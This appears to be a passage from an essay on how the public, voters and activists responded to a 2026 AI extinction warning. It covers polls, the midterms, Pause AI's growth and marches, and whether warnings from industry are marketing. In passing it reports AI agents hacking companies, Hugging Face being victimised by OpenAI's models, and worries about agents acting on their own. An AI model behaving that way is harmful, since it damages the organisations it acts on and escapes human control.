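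The partisan divide is easy to exaggerate. In POLITICO's poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Support for a pause was 44% among Trump voters and 58% among Harris voters. The gap was wider in the Economist/YouGov poll, where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The parties may differ more in how strongly people worry than in whether they worry, though the questions in the two polls were different. AP-NORC also found majorities in both parties for keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

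Campaigners still have reason to worry about the trend. If fear of extinction becomes identified with one party, some conservatives will avoid the subject because of who else talks about it, and a better message would not fix that.

### The November midterms

People can worry about AI without giving it much weight when they vote, and an election tests that weight better than a poll about AI does. Voters chose a new Congress on 3 November, eight weeks after the thread. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that the economy concerned voters most in NBC's exit polls. No exit poll seems to have published a ranking that included AI, so its rank is unknown. Pollsters choose the list of issues beforehand, and voters can't pick an issue that isn't on it.

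AI did enter the campaign through the issue of data centres. Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as prominent in major races, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. A data centre has a known site and may raise the neighbours' electricity bills, and a local politician can stop it. Trippenbach and colleagues would have predicted this opposition. It is less clear that the opposition reduces the risk of extinction, since a company that loses one site can build on another.

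Voters who cared about extinction also had no obvious way to vote on it. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought it was the better one on AI. When neither party has claimed an issue, even people who care a great deal about it may vote on something else, such as food prices.

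Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, described something similar to the Associated Press. His main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. He added that AI was going to evolve and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch was willing to talk about the subject and could describe both dangers without a campaigner's help. But he lacked efficacy, and a more alarming thread would not have given it to him.

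### New members, marches and letters

The polls show high concern but little sign that the thread raised it. The clearest change that autumn was in the behaviour of a small number of people. The evidence therefore doesn't fit very well with the conclusion that belief rose without any change in behaviour.

The strongest example comes from Britain. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had joined Pause AI UK's campaign in recent days. Its director, Joseph Miller, said that only he and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, had turned up to its first protest in 2023. He said the campaign had grown steadily for three years before Coxon's thread made its message suddenly make sense to people. Foot also attributes the surge to stories about AI agents hacking companies, and joining a campaign online may take no more than an email address. Even so, people joined for the first time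 within days of hearing an undiluted warning about extinction, which counts against the strongest version of the argument, that such warnings can't mobilize anyone.

Fewer people protested. About two dozen gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). A national walkout on 20 October reached 50 cities and campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in the city. San Francisco has more AI researchers than almost anywhere else, so if the thread had produced a mass movement in America, it should have been visible there.

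Turnout was higher in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people joined PauseAI's march on 21 November, which the group called its largest. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* mentions only "hundreds" at the same march, so 1,000 may be too high. Either number is a large increase on two people, and the march took place more than ten weeks after the thread, when the first excitement had presumably worn off. But if "tens of thousands" of people had joined in September, meaning at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of them marched.

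Not everyone who protested against AI that autumn was worried about extinction. In August, before Coxon resigned, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout. Some of its supporters in San Francisco carried signs about water and data centres. Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, organized another London march with Pull The Plug UK on 5 December, and hundreds of people joined. One placard read "Stop AI before it stops us", but the marchers also demanded limits on data centres. Counting everyone at these events would overstate how many people protested because they feared extinction.

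Campaigners most often ask people to write to their legislators, but very few people are known to have done so. Resistbot is a service that lets people sign an open letter by text message and send it to Congress. The letter that cited Coxon had 233 signatures by the middle of September. That is roughly one for every 680,000 views of Coxon's post, though the comparison is unfair because hardly any of those viewers can have seen the letter. A more detailed Resistbot letter, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late*, asked for independent safety tests and a ban on AI improving itself without approval. It had 1,394 signatures by 19 October.

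Telephone calls to representatives might point to a different conclusion, but nobody has published the number of calls. In mid-September, 5 Calls, a website that helps Americans phone their representatives, listed *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* second on its front page. It also listed a separate request to support an AI Kill Switch Act. The prominent placement shows what the organizers thought would interest people.

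All of this is very small compared with the level of concern. If 38% of American adults are very concerned about human survival, that is about 100 million people. But most people who are very concerned about climate change or nuclear weapons don't march either, so a low rate of protest doesn't show that the concern is insincere or that AI is unusual. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments suggest a more practical reason why so few people act. Few of those who saw the thread can have had anyone talk them through a petition and ask them to sign.

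### Whether the warnings are marketing

About half of the people in POLITICO's poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. There is some basis for this suspicion, because a company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinary, and investors may hear only that part. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and heading for what might be the largest stock market launch in history. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of marketing, shifting blame, or seeking rules that suit them.

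The charge fits Coxon and Hubinger poorly. Coxon no longer had a product to sell, and he publicly said his former employer was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger was giving similar warnings in 2022, before Claude existed. His statement that the company had no plan for its most serious problem would also hardly reassure an investor. Miller, answering the same charge for Pause AI UK, called the suspicion "totally understandable" and said he wished the danger were a hoax, but that many leading scientists took it seriously.

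Chief executives are a harder case, because they call for a slowdown while their companies continue to race. Some may be sincere and feel trapped, as Coxon said many researchers were, but the public has no good way to tell. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. Campaigners who quote these executives as their main witnesses are therefore relying on people whom most respondents don't trust much. The executives' motives also don't determine whether a warning is true, since a company might profit from describing a real danger. Evidence from outside the companies avoids part of this problem. Hugging Face, for example, was a victim of OpenAI's models and had no reason to advertise them.

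Lambert complains instead that the most extreme view of AI risk was the one that reached the public. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He takes biological dangers and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure seriously, and fears that people will dismiss those too if no catastrophe happens. He also thinks that employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, live in a closed world that distorts their forecasts, and that they overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development.

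His worry that people will later lose interest is reasonable, but polls taken within three weeks of the thread can't test it. They do show that people were still concerned about other dangers amid talk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms.

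Other critics attacked Coxon himself, saying he was a long-standing believer with organized support, not an ordinary employee whom the work had suddenly frightened. Lambert disagrees with Coxon about extinction but thinks he acted in good faith and that a substantial group of people at the leading companies share Coxon's views. Preparing a newspaper story and asking friends to share a post, as critics of a drug company would also do, does not make the post false.

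The criticism has some merit as a point about evidence. If Coxon had seen something new inside Anthropic that changed his mind, his resignation would be evidence about the danger. If he already believed that AI could kill everyone, it is mainly evidence that he was no longer willing to help build it. Hubinger's reply is limited in the same way, because he had held roughly the same view for at least four years. Readers who first learned in September 2026 that people at AI companies held this view learned something important about the companies, but not necessarily anything new about the probability of extinction.
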